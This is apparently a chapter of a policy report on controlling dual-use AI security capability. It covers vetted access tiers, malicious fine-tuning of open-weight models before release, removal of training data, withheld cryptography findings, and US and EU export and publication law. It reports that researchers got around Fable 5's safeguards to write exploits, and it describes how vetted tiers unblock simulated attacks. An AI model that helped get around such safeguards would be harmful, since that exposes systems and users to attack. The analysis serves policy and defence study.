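In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

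The reported motive was commercial. Researchers said DeepMind had also held back work in which its own models did badly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that its process tells researchers early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us.

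A delay could give defenders a head start if the company told them what was coming, but a purely commercial embargo makes them wait along with everyone else. It also doesn't stop another laboratory from finding the same method.

### Choosing who may use a model

A lab that runs a model on its own servers can block risky requests from most customers and relax the blocks for people it has vetted, which is called trusted access. OpenAI started such a programme for security work in February 2026 and added more levels in April. The highest level gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model OpenAI had trained further for security tasks.

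Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company did not think it should be the only one to decide who gets access (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). But OpenAI still reviews every application. Its rules as of June also forbade approved users to resell their access or build it into products for their own customers. A company could therefore use a port with this access to check its own code, but not to sell scans to others.

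The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how it merged Project Glasswing with its wider programme for security professionals in October. Anthropic tested the new levels with Claude Opus 5.5 on 10 simulated attacks of several stages each, making five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

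| Level | Who can get it | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access | Any customer | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by simulating attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Not reported | Not reported |

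Vetting therefore greatly changes what a customer can do with the same model. The test is weak evidence of how often the safeguards hinder legitimate work, because Defense Access isn't meant for carrying out attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that it is still trying to reduce wrongly blocked requests from programmers who want to write secure code.

These blocks also apply to ports that use Claude. A developer working alone, as Keyvan Hardani did on Mythos Research Edition, could apply for Defense Access but not for Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. Anthropic also requires most members to let it retain their data to look for misuse. None of these controls apply when a user connects the port to an open-weight model.

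Vetted access has helped the organisations that received it. Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security. Organisations outside the programme had to use weaker models during those months.

### Training a model towards its worst case

A laboratory that publishes weights can't choose who uses them, so it needs to know before release what the most dangerous users could do with them. Testing the model only as released would understate the risk, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing requests.

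OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. Before the release, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

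The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance what the best open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open-weight models is a direct attempt to measure marginal risk, but its result depends on how good OpenAI's researchers were at making the model dangerous and on the tools they had in 2025. In 2026 AISLE's nano-analyzer detected the FreeBSD flaw using the smaller gpt-oss model and a scaffold that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. A new scaffold can therefore make an old model more capable, although this use was defensive and doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to release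 the model. Özcan and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested the model voluntarily, against its own framework and without outside oversight.

A port's author could use the same method. For a bug-finding scaffold, the author would privately add any held-back component, run the port with the strongest open-weight model available on flaws that maintainers have already fixed, and compare the results with those of a scaffold that is already public. Running each scaffold once on the same 20 flaws, at no more than $30 a run, would cost at most $1,200. A test of this size would reveal only a large difference, and the author would need to repeat it when a much stronger open-weight model came out.

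### Removing dangerous training data

Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, less dangerous before publishing it. During development, the company found material about hacking in a collection of text used in one stage of training and in a set of practice tasks used in another. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed this material from both and kept the general programming material.

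Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without the removal, using an internal test in which a model tries to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The released model scored 81.0% and the comparison version 90.5%, The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

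Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. The released model failed twice as often as the comparison version but was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. As with Mythos Preview, much of this ability probably came from general programming skill, which Moonshot had kept.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". An internal score can't show whether Moonshot succeeded, because that depends on what other models can do on the same test.

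Removing data is usually harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because someone who wants the missing skill back has to find suitable material and teach it to the model. But further training restored part of what the Arc Institute had left out of Evo 2, and the same could happen with Kimi. Removing data also weakens the model for defenders, and Moonshot itself argued that open-weight models help organisations check older software that gets little attention.

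### Announcing a result without the method

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had first told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

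The companies wanted people to replace vulnerable systems sooner, and it would have been hard to ask for this without giving a reason. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to these standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

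Replacing cryptography across the internet takes much longer than patching an ordinary software flaw, and the joint statement gives no date for publishing the details. Until they are published, outsiders have to trust the companies and the government about how serious the weaknesses are.

An attacker can learn from even such a limited announcement that the weaknesses are in the mathematics, not in faulty programs, and that an AI model can help find them. The weaknesses probably affect the older public-key methods, since the recommended remedy is to adopt the new standards that replace them. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*, citing Axios, describes the difficulty as warning the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI.

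Knowing that a result exists can help others find it, mainly by making the search seem worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose a search would cost a hostile group $10 million and finding a weakness would be worth $100 million to it. The search makes sense only if the chance of success is above 10%. If an announcement that the weakness exists raises the group's estimate of that chance from 3% to 30%, the group will start looking, even though the search still costs the same.

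No historical case isolates this effect. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its atomic bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima, but it also had designs that spies had stolen. The AI cases have the same problem. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 showed that such a model was possible but also described how to build it. ShinkaEvolve's prompt included both the best known score and methods for reaching it.

The cases of copying suggest that a description of the method helps copiers much more than just knowing that a system works. evilsocket turned Cloudflare's detailed description into a program the same day. Kye Gomez had no description of Mythos Preview's architecture and could only guess at it.

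The two discoveries were also separate, which suggests that another laboratory with a similar model might have made one without announcing it. This supports the companies' decision to warn people. They used a version of this argument to defend continuing the research, saying that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). AFP took the companies' statement to mean that they were continuing it.

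### Conferences, licences and code hosts

The author of a port usually doesn't need permission to publish it. Three kinds of private rules may still apply, but they do little to stop someone determined to misuse the code.

Conferences can ask about safeguards before they accept a paper. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist, where they state whether they have described safeguards, such as usage guidelines, access restrictions or safety filters, for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. They may answer no if they explain why. Reviewers can take the answers into account, and the organisers can reject a paper that lacks the checklist. Authors also state whether they have released their code, so the checklist encourages both openness and caution. It does not apply to developers who post a port on GitHub without submitting a paper.

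A licence can forbid particular uses. BigScience, an international research project, released its BLOOM language model in 2022 under a Responsible AI License, which lists prohibited uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same prohibitions. To enforce the licence, the owner has to discover a breach, identify the person responsible and perhaps go to court. The threat of enforcement might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but is unlikely to deter a criminal group. Such licences also don't meet the usual definition of open source, which doesn't allow restrictions on the field of use. The MIT and Apache licences that cover Boltz-1 and OpenFold3 don't prohibit harmful uses.

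Code-hosting companies can act faster than a court. In March 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's code demonstrating an attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email server program. Many security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then revised its rules to explicitly allow dual-use security tools, including exploits. It still forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks. It may also restrict a dual-use project that people are abusing widely in an ongoing attack, though the project's owner can appeal.

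Under these rules, GitHub allows a bug-finding port even if it could help an attacker. If GitHub did remove one, copies would remain elsewhere, as happened with ARTEX.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Governments can do more than a website can, but the strongest measure so far targeted models that a company hosted itself. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Spencer Fane writes that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

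Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws and write demonstration exploits. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Its tests showed that GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 could reproduce the results. Much of the dispute was about marginal risk, and the government was restricting one company's models while leaving similar ones on sale.

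On 26 June the department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on standards for future releases.

OpenAI faced similar pressure without a formal order. At the government's request, it first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, but said this should not become the normal process, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. An executive order issued that month had created a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the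 government had still not published the scheme's details in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

It is also unclear whether the June order was lawful. Export rules were written for goods, software and technical information that move to another country or reach a foreign person. Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat this as a release of the model's technology. The department had itself told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

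Harvard Law Review argues that the rules don't treat being able to extract a technology as a transfer of it. That would counter an argument the government could make, that access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model by distillation. A customer with staff in Canada sued over the order on 23 June.

An order like this can stop a port from using a particular model, but it doesn't affect the port's code or any weights people have already downloaded.

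### Published code under US law

US export rules exempt published software. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software counts as "published" when people can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from a public website. Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* advises developers that this exempts most open-source software. A scaffold such as OpenEvolve, posted for anyone to copy, fits the exemption well.

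The exemption for published code can favour public release over more cautious private sharing. The US control list includes some software designed to create or deliver programs that break into computers, so Hardani might need a licence to send the exploit phase he held back to a few foreign researchers privately, but not to post the same code publicly.

Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, and so do computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Sivakumar warns in *Publication is not a Panacea* that separate rules for military technology may require permission before publication. The rule for gun files shows that the government can single out a kind of code it considers dangerous, and it could try to write a similar rule for software that builds exploits.

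Such a rule would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The digital rights group EFF fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that code is a form of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but left the government some room to regulate what the code does.

Weights are a harder case because people can't read them as they read code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they count as speech. The Biden administration briefly put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that open-weight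 models have escaped export limits so far, partly because nobody can contain weights after publication. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

China may be stricter about security tools. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to The Indian Express. If the final rules count public posting as an export, they could affect Chinese developers who publish agents like Villager.

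### Open-source exemptions in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. It exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they fall under its bans, its high-risk category or its transparency rules. Searching code for flaws is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the exemption should cover an open-source bug-finding scaffold. The rules for models don't apply to a scaffold that contains no weights.

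A developer who publishes a general-purpose model with open weights has more obligations. If the licence is free and open and the developer also publishes the architecture and instructions for use, they can skip much of the technical documentation, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, licences that forbid commercial use do not qualify for this exemption, but licences with narrow restrictions meant to protect safety can.

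The exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if the weights are free. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the tokens to 20 trillion would raise the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ and put the model over it. GPT-2 and its copies were trained with thousands of times fewer operations than the threshold.

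This threshold measures a model's size rather than what someone can do with it. Under the 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model is generally responsible as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing safeguards takes far less.

The table applies both sets of rules to four things an author might do:

| What the author does | US export rules | EU AI Act |
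|---|---|---|
| Posts a scaffold for anyone to copy | Clearly exempt in most cases | Exempt for most uses |
| Posts trained weights for anyone to copy | Exempt in practice, but courts have not settled how far the government could restrict them | Lighter duties for general-purpose models, but full duties above the systemic-risk threshold |
| Shares a held-back component privately | May need a licence, depending on the software and the recipient | Probably not covered if no business is involved |
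| Sells a port as an online service | Traditionally not an export, but the June order casts doubt on this | The open-source exemption doesn't apply |

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order the model's withdrawal. These powers are a serious threat to a company that does business in Europe, but much less useful against an anonymous developer in another country.
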